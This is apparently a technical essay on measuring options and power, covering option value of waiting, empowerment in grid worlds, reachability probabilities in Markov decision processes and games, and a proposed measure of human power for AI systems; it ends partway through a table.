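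The two measures therefore call for different rules. If the Dixit–Pindyck value is positive, one should wait. Quasi-option value has to be compared with the advantage of acting now, and Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that even this can be incomplete. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and brings in either 4 or 0 with equal chance, so investing now is worth 1 on average. A payoff that comes one period later is worth 90% as much. A firm that waits and invests only after good news can expect $0.9 \times 1/2 \times 3 = 1.35$, so it should wait. But the quasi-option value is only 0.45, well below the 1 from investing now. A now-or-never comparison leaves out the other 0.90, which is what the project would be worth if the firm carried it out later without learning anything.

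The name an author uses doesn't reliably identify the measure they mean. The OECD chapter defines quasi-option value as how much more waiting is worth than the better of developing now and preserving forever. For the valley, this is 5.

### When irreversibility is no reason to wait

In the valley, the planner chooses between full development and none. The case for caution is weaker when the planner can choose how much to invest. Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of better information reduces investment today if the value of one more unit of investment is a concave function of the investor's beliefs about the future, and increases it if the function is convex. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) reviews this basic result.

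One of Epstein's examples is a firm that has to buy its machines now but can hire workers later. Suppose its output is $K^{1/4}L^{1/2}$, where $K$ is the number of machines and $L$ the number of workers, and the wage is 1/4. If the firm hires the most profitable number of workers at price $p$, it earns $p^2\sqrt{K}$ before paying for the machines. The price will be 1 or 3 with equal probability. A firm that has to hire before it knows the price plans for the average price of 2 and expects to earn $4\sqrt{K}$. A firm that learns the price first expects to earn $\tfrac{1}{2}(1 + 9)\sqrt{K} = 5\sqrt{K}$. Each machine is worth 25% more to the second firm, so it should buy about 56% more machines, even though it can never sell them.

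Buying the machines is irreversible, but it also lets the firm respond to good news, because extra workers produce more when they have more machines. Narain and colleagues argue that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than Epstein's analysis suggests. They define it as a move towards the investment level that leaves the most freedom later, which need not be zero. This may preserve the principle that information favours flexibility, but it does not restore the advice to invest less. They also accept that the effect sometimes fails. According to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, it fails when people are very unwilling to trade consumption at one time for consumption at another.

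Waiting is also pointless if the planner can learn only by acting. Graham-Tomasi gives the example of oil under a wilderness, where finding out how much there is requires some drilling. If the planner could discover the valley's value only by developing it, preserving it would be worth 80 and developing it 100. A small test project is a compromise where possible.

A firm may also lose the investment to a competitor while it waits. If there is a constant 8% chance each year that another firm takes the opportunity, then in the standard case the firm must discount the opportunity at 12% a year instead of 4%, which raises $\beta$ from 2 to 3. The project then has to be worth only 1.5 times its cost, instead of twice its cost. Some firms even invest early to keep rivals out, in which case they gain from committing themselves rather than from information.

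However, competition does not always remove the reason to wait. Dixit and Pindyck considered an industry that any firm may enter and where every firm faces the same uncertain demand. New entrants hold down prices when demand is high, but existing firms bear their losses alone when demand is low. A new firm therefore still needs a margin above its costs before it invests.

In climate policy, early action and waiting are both partly irreversible. Spending on emission cuts is hard to recover if warming turns out to be mild, which is a reason to wait. But emissions continue during the delay, and some of the damage may be permanent. The OECD chapter calls for including both irreversibilities in the calculation, and which one matters more depends on the values used in it.

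Suppose warming will cause damage of either 200 or nothing, with equal chance, and a government can spend 60 now to prevent all of it. If the government waits to learn which, it can still spend the 60 later, but by then part of the damage is unavoidable. If that part is 10%, waiting costs $\tfrac{1}{2}(60 + 20) = 40$ on average, so the government should wait. If it is 50%, waiting costs $\tfrac{1}{2}(60 + 100) = 80$, so the government should act now. The two choices cost the same when 30% of the damage is unavoidable. Real governments don't know these probabilities, and waiting reduces that uncertainty only if they learn something about them in the meantime.

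### Whether firms and people wait

Mines and oil wells are good places to test the theory because they are expensive to build and hard to reuse, and their products have public prices. *Testing the Option Value Theory of Irreversible Investment* compares capacity investments at Canadian copper mines with the trigger price that the theory implies. The model explained the size and timing of the investments well.

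Ryan Kellogg's 2014 study of oil drilling in Texas tests the role of uncertainty more closely. Kellogg used the prices of financial options on oil to estimate the volatility the market expected. When expected volatility changed, companies adjusted their drilling by about as much as the theory prescribes. The theory did less well on its own in Paul Décaire, Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard's 2020 study of drilling decisions, which found that what neighbouring firms did was as important in explaining when a firm drilled as standard factors such as volatility. This fits the idea of waiting for information, since a neighbour's well reveals something about the rock nearby. In the standard model, however, a firm that waits learns only how the project's value has changed.

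Managers may invest this way without calculating $\beta$. In the standard case, a project at the trigger is worth twice its cost and pays 4% of that value, or 8% of the cost. A manager who refuses any project that initially earns less than 8% of its cost would invest at the same moment as one who had solved the equation. But this fixed rule would not respond to changes in volatility, so it explains a high average threshold more easily than it explains Kellogg's result.

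Laboratory evidence also supports Henry's basic prediction. In *Experimental evidence on the irreversibility effect*, people made a portfolio decision followed by an investment decision. Those who expected more information before the second decision chose more reversible positions in the first.

Environmental studies give mixed evidence on how much waiting is worth. The OECD chapter describes a 2008 study by Corrigan and colleagues of 158 people's willingness to pay for cleaner water in Clear Lake, Iowa. People would need compensation to commit now instead of waiting a year to learn more, and the study estimated this compensation at more than 75% of their total willingness to pay. But a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests by Bulte and colleagues found that quasi-option value justified only some additional conservation. It mattered considerably less than the value placed on the forests' benefits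 to the rest of the world, and how fast forest land was expected to become more valuable as it grew scarcer.

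## Empowerment as a count of reachable states in grid worlds

A firm that values an option to wait has to estimate prices and costs. A robot without a task has nothing similar to estimate, but its designer may still want it to stay where it could do a lot. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed empowerment for such cases in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005). They started from the observation that mobility in Othello, money, and high status in a group of chimpanzees all let whoever has them do more. Their 2008 paper, *Keep Your Options Open*, describes the measure as a generalized form of mobility.

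Counting an agent's actions does not measure its control, because an agent with a hundred actions that all have the same result has no control. It can also be unclear whether two results are the same. In *Empowerment: A Universal Agent-Centric Measure of Control* (2005), Klyubin and colleagues use the example of turning a page with the left or right hand. The results are the same if one looks only at the page, but different if one also feels which hand moved. Klyubin and colleagues resolve this by considering only what reaches the agent's own sensors.

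Let $A$ be a sequence of $n$ actions, chosen in advance, and let $S_n$ be what the agent senses after carrying it out from state $s$. Empowerment is the highest mutual information between the two, over all ways of choosing the sequence at random:

$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S_n)$$

One can think of the agent as sending a message to its later self, which has to work out from $S_n$ alone which sequence the agent chose. Because of the maximum, the measure depends on what the agent could do from $s$, not on what it does, so staying still in a good position does not lower it.

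### From information to a count

Suppose that each sequence has one certain result. Mutual information is $H(S_n) - H(S_n \mid A)$. Anyone who knows the sequence then knows the result, so the second term is zero and only $H(S_n)$ is left to maximize. If the agent can reach $N$ different states, this entropy is at most $\log_2 N$. The agent can attain that limit by picking one sequence for each reachable state and choosing among these $N$ sequences with equal probability. Therefore:

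$$\mathfrak{E}_n(s) = \log_2 N$$

If the agent may also stay put, $N$ is the size of the reachable set.

Take a grid of 5 by 5 cells in which the agent can move north, east, south or west, or stay. A move into the outer wall leaves it where it was. In two steps, an agent at the centre can reach 13 cells: its own, the four next to it, the four diagonal ones, and the four that are two cells away in a straight line. Its empowerment is $\log_2 13$, or 3.70 bits. An agent in a corner can reach only 6 cells, which gives 2.58 bits. The counts for the whole grid are:

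$$\begin{pmatrix} 6 & 8 & 9 & 8 & 6 \\ 8 & 11 & 12 & 11 & 8 \\ 9 & 12 & 13 & 12 & 9 \\ 8 & 11 & 12 & 11 & 8 \\ 6 & 8 & 9 & 8 & 6 \end{pmatrix}$$

An agent that always moves to the neighbouring cell with the highest count ends up at the centre.

Counting action sequences instead would miss all of this, because the agent has $5 \times 5 = 25$ two-step sequences in every cell. From the centre, five of them lead back to the centre, two lead to each of the eight surrounding cells, and one leads to each of the four cells farther out. If the agent picked among the 25 at random, the entropy of its final position would therefore be 3.54 bits rather than 3.70.

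To get the full 3.70 bits, the agent has to favour sequences that end in states few other sequences lead to. Mohamed and Rezende (2015) derive the right weights in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. If $k$ sequences end in the same state, each gets a weight of $1/k$. Together they contribute $k \times 1/k = 1$, so the weights of all the sequences add up to the number of reachable states.

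Mohamed and Rezende illustrate this with a tree in which the agent goes up or down at each node. Suppose the branches merge, so that up-then-down ends in the same place as down-then-up. Three moves then give eight paths but only four end states, which one, three, three and one of the paths reach. The paths amount to 3 bits and the end states to 2. An agent that chose its moves by tossing a coin would usually finish in one of the two middle states, and the entropy of its end state would be only 1.81 bits. (Some agents do aim for variety in their paths, which is a different goal.)

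### Mazes, boxes and keys

Klyubin and colleagues first tried the measure in a 10-by-10 maze with walls between some cells. The agent had the same five actions and sensed its exact position. With a horizon of one step, empowerment ranged from 1 bit in a dead end, where the agent can only stay or leave, to 2.32 bits in a cell with no walls. With five steps, it ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells).

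Cells with high ten-step empowerment also tended to have a low average distance to all the other cells. If this holds generally, an agent could find a central position by looking only a few steps ahead. Klyubin and colleagues note that the two measures would no longer correspond if a predator entered the maze. Once the predator has eaten the agent, every action has the same effect, so empowerment is zero, whereas average distance does not account for the danger. Salge and colleagues add that nobody had worked out in which environments empowerment, the local measure, tracks average distance, the global one. It cannot track it if the world changes just beyond the horizon.

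Ji and colleagues have since proved that empowered states are central in a different sense. Suppose a forecaster knows where the agent starts but not what it plans, and assigns probabilities to the possible results so that the worst-case surprise is as small as possible. They show that this minimum equals the agent's empowerment. For the agent at the centre of the 5 by 5 grid, the best forecast gives each of the 13 reachable cells a probability of 1/13, so the surprise is $\log_2 13$ bits whichever cell the agent goes to. The result also covers uncertain outcomes. It does not imply that an empowered state is physically central.

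The box-pushing experiment shows how much the count depends on the agent's sensors. On an endless grid without obstacles, the agent can reach $2n^2 + 2n + 1$ cells in $n$ steps, which is 61 cells for five steps. Klyubin and colleagues put a box on one cell and varied whether the agent could push the box and whether it could sense where the box was.

| | Box does not move | Agent can push the box |
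|---|---|---|
| Agent does not sense the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |
| Agent senses the box | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.93 to 7.79 bits |

A box that cannot move slightly lowers empowerment in the cells around it, from 61 reachable cells to as few as 58, because it blocks the agent's path. Sensing the box makes no difference, since its position never changes. A box that the agent can push but not sense has no effect on empowerment. If the agent can both push and sense the box, empowerment is highest near it, at about 220 distinguishable results.

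A two-step example explains the increase. Suppose the box is immediately east of the agent. The agent can reach 13 cells, three of them with the box in either of two places. For example, it can end where it started by stepping east and then west, which moves the box, or by staying put, which does not. An agent that senses the box can therefore distinguish 16 results, which gives 4 bits. It could already produce all 16 without sensing the box, but it could not tell some of them apart.

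This makes the measure adjustable. In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026), for instance, the designer selects which parts of the future state an agent seeks to control. An agent's empowerment therefore depends on this choice as well as on the world, so two observers who disagree about what the agent should notice will also disagree about where it has the most power.

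A key has a larger effect than a box because it lets the agent enter places it otherwise couldn't. Mohamed and Rezende placed an agent in a world of two rooms separated by a locked door. Empowerment was highest near the key until the agent picked it up, and near the door afterwards.

Ji and colleagues built a similar test on a 5 by 5 grid. The agent starts at the bottom of the middle column, and the key is at the top. The agent can move, stay still, pick up the key, or put it back. It cannot enter the shaded parts of the grid without the key. They calculated the empowerment of each state and used it as the only reward in training. The trained agent went to the key, picked it up, and then moved to the centre of the grid.

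The agent goes past the centre to get the key, rather than stopping there, because standing at the centre with the key is a different state from standing there without it. If only the middle column were open without the key, for example, an agent at the centre could reach 5 cells in two steps without it and 13 with it. This behaviour looks like planning to use a tool, although the reward is not defined in terms of the key or any purpose it might serve. However, the designers had to include the key in the state, and the grid is small enough to calculate everything almost exactly.

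### The choice of horizon

With a horizon of one step, an agent in a cell with free neighbours on all sides has the same empowerment whether it is in an open field or a small room. A longer horizon reveals the difference, but one that is too long hides it again. In the empty 5 by 5 grid:

| Steps | Cells reachable from the centre | Cells reachable from a corner | Difference in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
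| 1 | 5 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 2 | 13 | 6 | 1.12 |
| 4 | 25 | 15 | 0.74 |
| 8 | 25 | 25 | 0 |

In eight steps, the agent can reach all 25 cells from any cell, so the measure gives it no reason to prefer one to another. Salge and colleagues describe the same effect in the maze at a horizon of 100 steps. They call it the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods", in which an agent that can do everything from everywhere finds no structure in the world. Sensors that are too good also make all positions tie. If the agent could sense every action it had ever taken, each sequence of actions would lead to a different state.

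*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) objects that the horizon is arbitrary and ignores how much the agent discounts the future. The paper also shows that letting the horizon grow without limit does not always remove the need to choose one. Suppose an agent must move at every step, and each of three side rooms connects only to a central hall. Starting in the hall, the agent can be in any of the three rooms after an odd number of steps, but only in the hall after an even number. As the horizon grows, its empowerment therefore keeps alternating between 1.58 bits and zero.

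Letting the agent stay put would fix this example. Ji and colleagues offer a more general fix, which is to stop the process at a random step. After each step, the process continues with probability $\gamma$, the discount factor, and the measure is based on the state where the process stops. Odd and even steps then both count, and nearby states count for more than distant ones. The key experiment used a $\gamma$ of 0.99, which gives an average of 99 steps.

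This ties the horizon to the agent's discounting, as Turner and colleagues wanted, but someone still has to choose $\gamma$ if the agent has no discount rate of its own. That choice affects which places are most empowered. Ji and colleagues divided an 8 by 8 grid in two with a wall that had a single opening in a corner. With a $\gamma$ of 0.5, which gives an average horizon of one step, the middle of each half was most empowered. With a $\gamma$ of 0.95, which gives an average of 19 steps, the opening was most empowered.

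Klyubin and colleagues treat the horizon as the agent's foresight, so a short horizon describes a short-sighted agent rather than being an error. This is reasonable for modeling an animal, but less useful for measuring how much power a person has, since a person's power to do something next year doesn't depend on whether they have thought about it.

### Control over the states in between

Turner and colleagues also object that a count taken at one moment leaves out what happens on the way. In a simple version of their example, a traveller can spend tonight in Lyon or Dijon, and will then settle in Nice or Geneva. In one rail network, Lyon connects only to Nice and Dijon only to Geneva. In another, both cities connect to both destinations. In either network the traveller has two possible locations tonight and two on every later night, so empowerment is 1 bit at every horizon. But someone who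 wants to see Lyon and live in Geneva can do so only in the second network.

Turner and colleagues suggest fixing this by measuring the information that actions carry about the whole series of states rather than only the last one. Klyubin and colleagues had noted in 2005 that a sequence of sensor readings could replace the single final reading. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) takes the same approach and also lets each action depend on everything that has happened so far. If every action has only one possible result, the measure equals the logarithm of the number of distinct histories. The first rail network allows two itineraries and the second allows four, so they score 1 bit and 2 bits.

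Turner and colleagues still prefer their own measure, POWER, which averages over goals. Counting histories also has a drawback. In the 5 by 5 grid, an agent at the centre has 25 distinct two-step histories, compared with 11 for an agent in the corner. The centre still ranks higher, but its 25 histories include stepping north and back, stepping south and back, and standing still, all of which leave the agent in the same place. Counting the 13 possible final positions is better if only the final position matters to the agent, while counting all 25 histories is better if the stops along the way matter too. Choosing between them requires knowing something about what the agent might want, and much of the appeal of counting was that it avoided that question.

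### How finely to divide the world

Dividing every cell of a grid into four positions that the agent can choose between adds 2 bits to the empowerment of every state and leaves their ranking unchanged. Uneven division can change the ranking. If the designer records eight positions in one corner cell and only one in every other cell, an agent in that corner can reach 13 states in two steps, the same as an agent at the centre. Empowerment is somewhat less sensitive to this than a plain count of states, because the extra positions would not raise it if chance decided which one the agent ended up in.

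A continuous world has infinitely many positions, so an agent with perfect control and perfect sensors would have infinite empowerment almost anywhere. Researchers usually avoid this by assuming that the sensors make small random errors. *C-STEP* (2026), which applies empowerment to safe movement in robots, shows that the size of the error then hardly matters for choosing between states. An agent that can reach any point on a line of length $L$, and senses its position with a typical error of $\varepsilon$, has an empowerment of roughly $\log_2(L/\varepsilon)$ bits plus a constant. Halving the error adds 1 bit everywhere, so a position with 8 metres of free track still has 2 bits more than one with 2 metres. This difference stays the same as long as the error is equal everywhere and small compared with the distances involved.

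Even with a fair division, the count may measure distinctions that nobody cares about. Ji and colleagues prove this for continuous worlds with a simple construction. An agent starts in one state and has $K$ options, each of which takes it directly to its own destination, where it stays. All the destinations lie inside a ball of radius $\varepsilon$. With the random clock, there is a probability of $1 - \gamma$ that the process stops before the agent has moved, in which case the final state reveals nothing. Otherwise the final state identifies the option exactly. Empowerment is therefore:

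$$\mathfrak{E} = \gamma \log_2 K$$

Empowerment grows without limit as $K$ increases, however small the ball is. Suppose that the value of a place changes by at most one unit per metre. Two points in the ball are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, so the average rewards of any two options differ by at most $2\gamma\varepsilon$. With a $\gamma$ of 0.95, a thousand destinations within a millimetre of a common centre give about 9.5 bits of empowerment, but choosing the best rather than the worst raises the agent's average reward by less than 0.002 units. Two destinations 100 metres apart give only 0.95 bits, but choosing the better one could raise the average reward by up to 95 units.

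Coarser sensors would solve this case, since an agent that could not detect a millimetre would treat the whole ball as one place. But a millimetre matters far more to a surgeon than to a hiker, so choosing the right resolution again requires some idea of what is valuable. Ji and colleagues' positive result, that empowerment in a finite world guarantees some ability to adapt to unknown rewards, also depends on an assumption of this kind. The assumption is that when a state is split into two equal parts, the variance of the reward for each part doubles. Otherwise the split alone would reduce how much an agent's average reward could vary.

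### When there are too many sequences to list

With five actions there are 3,125 sequences of five steps and nearly 9.8 million of ten. As *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026) points out, each further step multiplies the number by the number of actions, which puts a practical limit on the horizon. On the endless grid, those 9.8 million sequences lead to only 221 cells, so a program can avoid most of the work by merging sequences that reach the same cell. This doesn't work when the agent also changes its surroundings, because two sequences may end at the same cell but leave blocks in different places, which allows different moves afterwards.

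Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, faced this problem with an agent that could rearrange a three-dimensional world of blocks modelled on the game Minecraft. They measured only how many locations the agent could reach, and estimated that number by trying $m$ random sequences and counting the different locations where they ended. If a random sequence ends in state $s$ with probability $p(s)$, the chance of missing that state every time is $(1 - p(s))^m$. The average number of states found is then:

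$$N - \sum_{s} (1 - p(s))^m$$

The estimate is never too high, but how far it falls short depends on how evenly the sequences are spread across the end states. In one test case, ten states are equally easy to reach, and 20 sampled sequences reach 8.8 of them on average. In another, 91% of sequences end in one state and the other nine states get 1% each. In that case, 20 samples reach an average of only 2.6 states, and 100 samples reach 6.7.

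Sampling tends to miss states that require an exact sequence of actions. On the endless grid, only one ten-step sequence leads to the cell ten steps due north, and 10,000 random samples have about a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it. An agent that relies on sampling will therefore undervalue a long, narrow passage. Sampling errors also make the agent's decisions partly random. Salge and colleagues found that this sometimes helped, because it led agents to adapt to the same surroundings in different ways.

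An earlier method by Anthony and colleagues, impoverished empowerment, is more selective. It lists all short action sequences, keeps the few that contribute most to empowerment, and continues only from the states where those sequences end. When several sequences lead to the same state, it keeps just one.

Mohamed and Rezende avoid listing action sequences by training a neural network to predict, from the first and last states, which actions came between. The better its predictions, the more information the actions must have carried. Poor predictions make the estimate too low, never too high. In small rooms where they could also calculate empowerment exactly, the estimates peaked in the same places as the exact values, even though the network was given only 20-by-20-pixel images. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026) pursues the same aim over longer horizons by training agents to seek states from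 which they could control events many steps later.

In a deterministic grid world, random sampling needs only one visit to a state to prove that the agent can reach it reliably, because the same actions from the same start always lead to the same state. When actions are noisy, the agent may have reached the state by luck.

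## Reaching an outcome by chance and reaching it at will

A plain count of reachable states treats a lottery ticket holder's chance of being rich next week the same as money already in the bank. This isn't a problem when every action has one certain result, because the agent can then reach at will any state it can reach at all, and empowerment is the logarithm of the count. When results depend partly on chance, the measures can rank the same situations differently.

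### Three rooms

Room A has two levers, and each always produces its own outcome. Room B has three levers and three outcomes. Each lever produces its own target outcome with probability 0.8 and each of the other two with probability 0.1. Room C has ten levers, but they all spin the same wheel, which produces each of ten outcomes with probability 0.1.

The person in the room knows these probabilities and pulls one lever, once. For the last row of the table, they also know the value of each outcome, and these values are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the corridor calculation.

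| Measure | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes with some chance | 2 | 3 | 10 |
| Outcomes obtainable for certain | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Outcomes obtainable with at least 75% probability | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Sum of reach probabilities | 2 | 2.4 | 1 |
| Empowerment (bits) | 1 | 0.66 | 0 |
| Average value when pulling the best lever | 0.667 | 0.675 | 0.500 |

An outcome's reach probability is the highest probability with which the person can bring it about. In room A, both outcomes have a reach probability of 1, so the sum is 2. The choice of lever carries $\log_2 2 = 1$ bit, and the better of two random values averages 2/3.

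In room B, the best way to get an outcome is to pull its own lever, which works 80% of the time. No outcome is certain, but all three pass the 75% mark, and their reach probabilities add up to 2.4. To find the empowerment, suppose the person pulls the three levers equally often. Each outcome then comes up a third of the time, which is an entropy of 1.58 bits. Someone who knows which lever the person pulled is still uncertain about the outcome by

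$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 2 \times 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.92 \text{ bits}$$

The difference is 0.66 bits. No other mix of levers gives a larger difference, because all three levers work the same way. The best of three outcomes is worth 0.75 on average, and the other two average 0.375. A person who aims for the best one gets $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.375 = 0.675$ on average.

In room C, the choice of lever makes no difference. Each outcome has a reach probability of 0.1, the levers carry no information, and the person gets the average value of an outcome, 0.5. The reach probabilities add up to 1, however many slots the wheel has.

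Counting every outcome that has some chance of happening puts room C far ahead, although it is the only room where the person has no influence. Counting only outcomes the person can reach with certainty avoids this mistake but gives room B no higher a score than room C. A probability threshold is a compromise, but the scores can depend heavily on where it is set. For example, raising it from 75% to 81% cuts room B's score from three to zero.

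The other measures all rank room C last but differ on A and B, because they trade off the number of outcomes against reliability at different rates. If we vary how often room B's levers hit their targets and split the misses evenly, room B overtakes room A on summed reach probability above 66.7%, on average value above 77.8%, and on empowerment above about 89.6%. At 80%, room B is ahead on the first two measures and behind on empowerment. Empowerment is the strictest because any uncertainty about the result lowers it. Average value is less strict because a miss still produces an outcome that may be nearly as good as the target.

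How bad a miss is depends on how the outcomes' values are distributed. If each outcome has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worthless, room B is worth 0.024 and room A 0.020. If instead each outcome has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being worthless and is otherwise worth 1, room A is worth 0.9999 and room B 0.997, because a person in room A can almost always avoid a worthless outcome, while a lever in room B may produce one by accident. Any measure that averages over goals, including Turner and colleagues' POWER, depends on assumptions about this distribution.

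### Calculating a reach probability

The reach probability is easy to find when the agent has one lever to pull, but over many steps its best action may depend on what has happened so far. Engineers who verify randomized systems have studied this problem for decades. *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024) gives the example of a robot that should reach an interesting research site with the highest possible probability.

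The standard method is value iteration. Let $V(s)$ be the reach probability of a target from state $s$. It is 1 at the target and 0 at a dead end from which the target is out of reach. Everywhere else, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) sets out, it satisfies

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

One starts with $V = 0$ everywhere except the target and applies the right-hand side repeatedly. After $k$ rounds, $V(s)$ is the highest probability of reaching the target within $k$ steps.

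Suppose a person wants to get into a library. The door opens on half of all attempts, and the person can keep trying. A ladder to a window works 80% of the time, but otherwise it breaks and drops the person into a walled yard with no way out. With one step left, the ladder is better, at 0.8 against 0.5. With two steps, the person should try the door first and use the ladder only if the door doesn't open, which gives a $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.9$ chance of getting in. With three steps, the best chance is 0.95. It approaches 1 as the number of steps grows, and a person with unlimited time should use only the door.

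Getting into the library is certain in one sense but not in another. A person who keeps trying the door gets in with probability 1, which specialists call almost-sure reachability. But no fixed number of attempts guarantees entry, because the door could in principle stick every time. Entry within ten steps, for example, is only very probable.

Retrying would also change the ranking of the rooms. Suppose the person in room C may spin again whenever they dislike the result. Their chance of getting a chosen outcome within $n$ spins is $1 - 0.9^n$, which first exceeds 75% at the fourteenth spin. With unlimited spins, they can get any of the ten outcomes almost surely, so room C offers more than room A. Whether a chance of reaching an outcome counts as power therefore depends partly on whether the person can try again.

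A practical flaw of value iteration is that it approaches the answer from below without showing how far away it is. For example, each minute a walker lost in fog has a 0.1% chance of finding a hut and a 0.1% chance of falling into a ravine, and otherwise keeps walking. The two outcomes are equally likely, so the true probability of finding the hut is 50%. The estimate is 0.1% after one round and just under 0.2% after two. A program that stops when the estimate changes by less than 0.1 percentage points would stop there and report 0.2% instead of 50%.

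According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, the popular verification programs had no sound rule for when to stop until about a decade before the paper. Interval iteration provides one by running a second calculation downwards from 1. The true value always lies between the two results, so the program can stop when they are close enough. For the walker, the gap after $k$ rounds is $0.998^k$, which takes about 2,300 rounds to fall below 0.01.

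The upper estimate stays too high if the agent can wait forever. For a walker who can sit indefinitely, it stays at 1, because sitting never rules out finding the hut later. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes how to transform the parts of the model where an agent can linger so that both calculations converge without changing the reach probability.

### When an opponent interferes

Unlike a wheel, an opponent has an interest in the result, so the natural counterpart of a reach probability is the highest probability that the agent can guarantee whatever the opponent does. *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games* (2012) defines the value of such a game this way.

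Suppose an opponent chooses the slot on the wheel in room C. Ten outcomes are still possible, but the person's guarantee for each one falls from 0.1 to zero, because the opponent can always choose another. Now suppose the levers in room B still hit 80% of the time, but an opponent decides where the misses go. The guarantees stay at 0.8. But if the opponent knows the values and sends every miss to the worst outcome, the average value falls from 0.675 to $0.8 \times 0.75 + 0.2 \times 0.25 = 0.65$, which is less than room A offers.

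If the agent and its opponent move at the same time, the agent may also need to be unpredictable. Suppose each picks one of two numbers, and a gate opens for the agent only if the numbers match. A fixed choice guarantees nothing, since the opponent can pick the other number, but choosing by coin toss guarantees a 1/2 probability that the gate opens. When the agent faces only chance, choosing randomly never improves its best probability of reaching an outcome.

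Some of these games have no best strategy. In one, a child hiding behind a wall wants to run home, and an opponent holds a single snowball. If the child runs just as the opponent throws, the child is hit and loses. If the child runs while the opponent waits, or stays hidden while the opponent throws, the child gets home safely. If the child stays hidden and the opponent waits, they play another round.

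The child can run with a small probability $\varepsilon$ in each round. If the opponent ever throws, the snowball hits with probability $\varepsilon$. If the opponent never throws, the child eventually runs and gets home. The child therefore wins with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero. No strategy guarantees a win with probability 1, because any chance of running risks a hit, and a child who never runs doesn't get home if the opponent waits.

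*Bounded Rationality in Concurrent Parity Games* (2011) distinguishes winning almost surely, where one strategy wins with probability 1, from winning limit-surely, where the player can only get as close to 1 as they like. The player trying to avoid the target, however, always has an optimal strategy in finite games, and it depends only on the current state, according to *Optimal strategies in concurrent reachability games* (2021). The paper also gives a procedure for finding the states from which the player seeking the target has an optimal strategy. A definition of power as the highest probability over all strategies therefore has to allow for a value that strategies can approach but not reach.

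### Ranking situations by predictability

These calculations require either probabilities or a hostile opponent. But an agent often faces people who are neither random nor hostile, and whose choices it cannot predict. *An Axiomatic Approach to Predictability of Outcomes in an Interactive Setting* (Bervoets, 2009) models this situation with game forms, which list each person's strategies and the outcome of every combination of strategies, but leave out preferences and probabilities.

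Each strategy leaves open a set of possible outcomes. Bervoets' CardMin criterion ranks game forms by the number of outcomes in the smallest of these sets, with lower numbers better. The CardMax criterion does the same with the largest set. In one of the paper's examples, one of the first player's strategies can end in four outcomes and another in three, so the CardMin score is 3 and the CardMax score is 4.

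If we treat chance as another player, every lever leaves open one outcome in room A, three in room B and ten in room C. Both criteria therefore rank A above B and B above C, the reverse of the ranking by how many outcomes have some chance of occurring. Each possible outcome adds to an option count because the agent might get it, even unintentionally, but that possibility also makes the result less predictable.

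The axioms also invert Pattanaik and Xu's theorem, which required two items to offer more freedom than one. Bervoets instead requires two possible outcomes to offer less predictability than one. Under an independence condition like theirs, adding the same new outcome to both sides does not reverse a ranking. For people with only one strategy, these and some technical conditions force a ranking by the number of possible outcomes. Bervoets extends this to people with several strategies by adding an axiom similar to one of Kreps's: an extra strategy that is less predictable than the existing ones changes nothing, since the person can ignore it. The result is CardMin. Requiring instead that an extra, more predictable strategy changes nothing gives CardMax.

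Since the criteria don't use probabilities, room B would score the same if its levers hit only a third of the time. Bervoets also points out that the criteria don't depend on what the outcomes are. They rank a game that pays 10 or 11 dollars above one that pays one of five amounts between 100 and 140 dollars. They also rate an unknown choice between a Chinese and a French restaurant as more predictable than one among five Italian restaurants.

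A room with one lever and one certain outcome ties with room A under both criteria, so predictability alone cannot measure power. Bervoets treats predictability as one part of freedom and suggests combining it with the number of strategies.

An earlier paper, *Freedom of Choice in a Social Context* (Bervoets, 2006), also takes the person's own preferences into account. It compares game forms either by the best outcome that could occur (the Max criterion) or by the best outcome that the person can guarantee (MaxMin). In room A, both criteria give the better of the two outcomes. In room C, Max gives the best of the ten outcomes and MaxMin gives the worst.

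A list of a person's own actions is not enough, because their prospects can change while the list stays the same. The paper gives two examples. In the first, a new law lets neighbours hunt in a forest where someone has walked every weekend. The walker may still enter the forest, but now risks being shot. In the second, a country that permits only traditional medicine starts allowing doctors to practise modern medicine as well, which improves patients' prospects without giving them any new actions of their own.

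### Giving unreliable goals less weight

A different approach keeps the probabilities and decides how much an unreliable outcome should count. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, designed such a measure for AI systems that are supposed to increase people's power without guessing their goals. A goal is any set of states that a person might want to bring about. If $V(s,g)$ is the probability that the person attains goal $g$ from state $s$, their power in bits is:

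$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g V(s,g)^{\zeta}$$

The exponent $\zeta$ sets how much reliability matters. At $\zeta = 1$ the formula is the logarithm of the summed probabilities. At $\zeta = 2$, a goal that the person attains 80% of the time counts as 0.64 of a certain one, and a goal with a 10% chance counts as a hundredth. If each outcome is a goal and the person always pulls the best lever for it, the rooms score as follows:

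| $\zeta$ | Room A | Room B | Room C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.26 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.94 | −3.32 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.62 | −6.64 |

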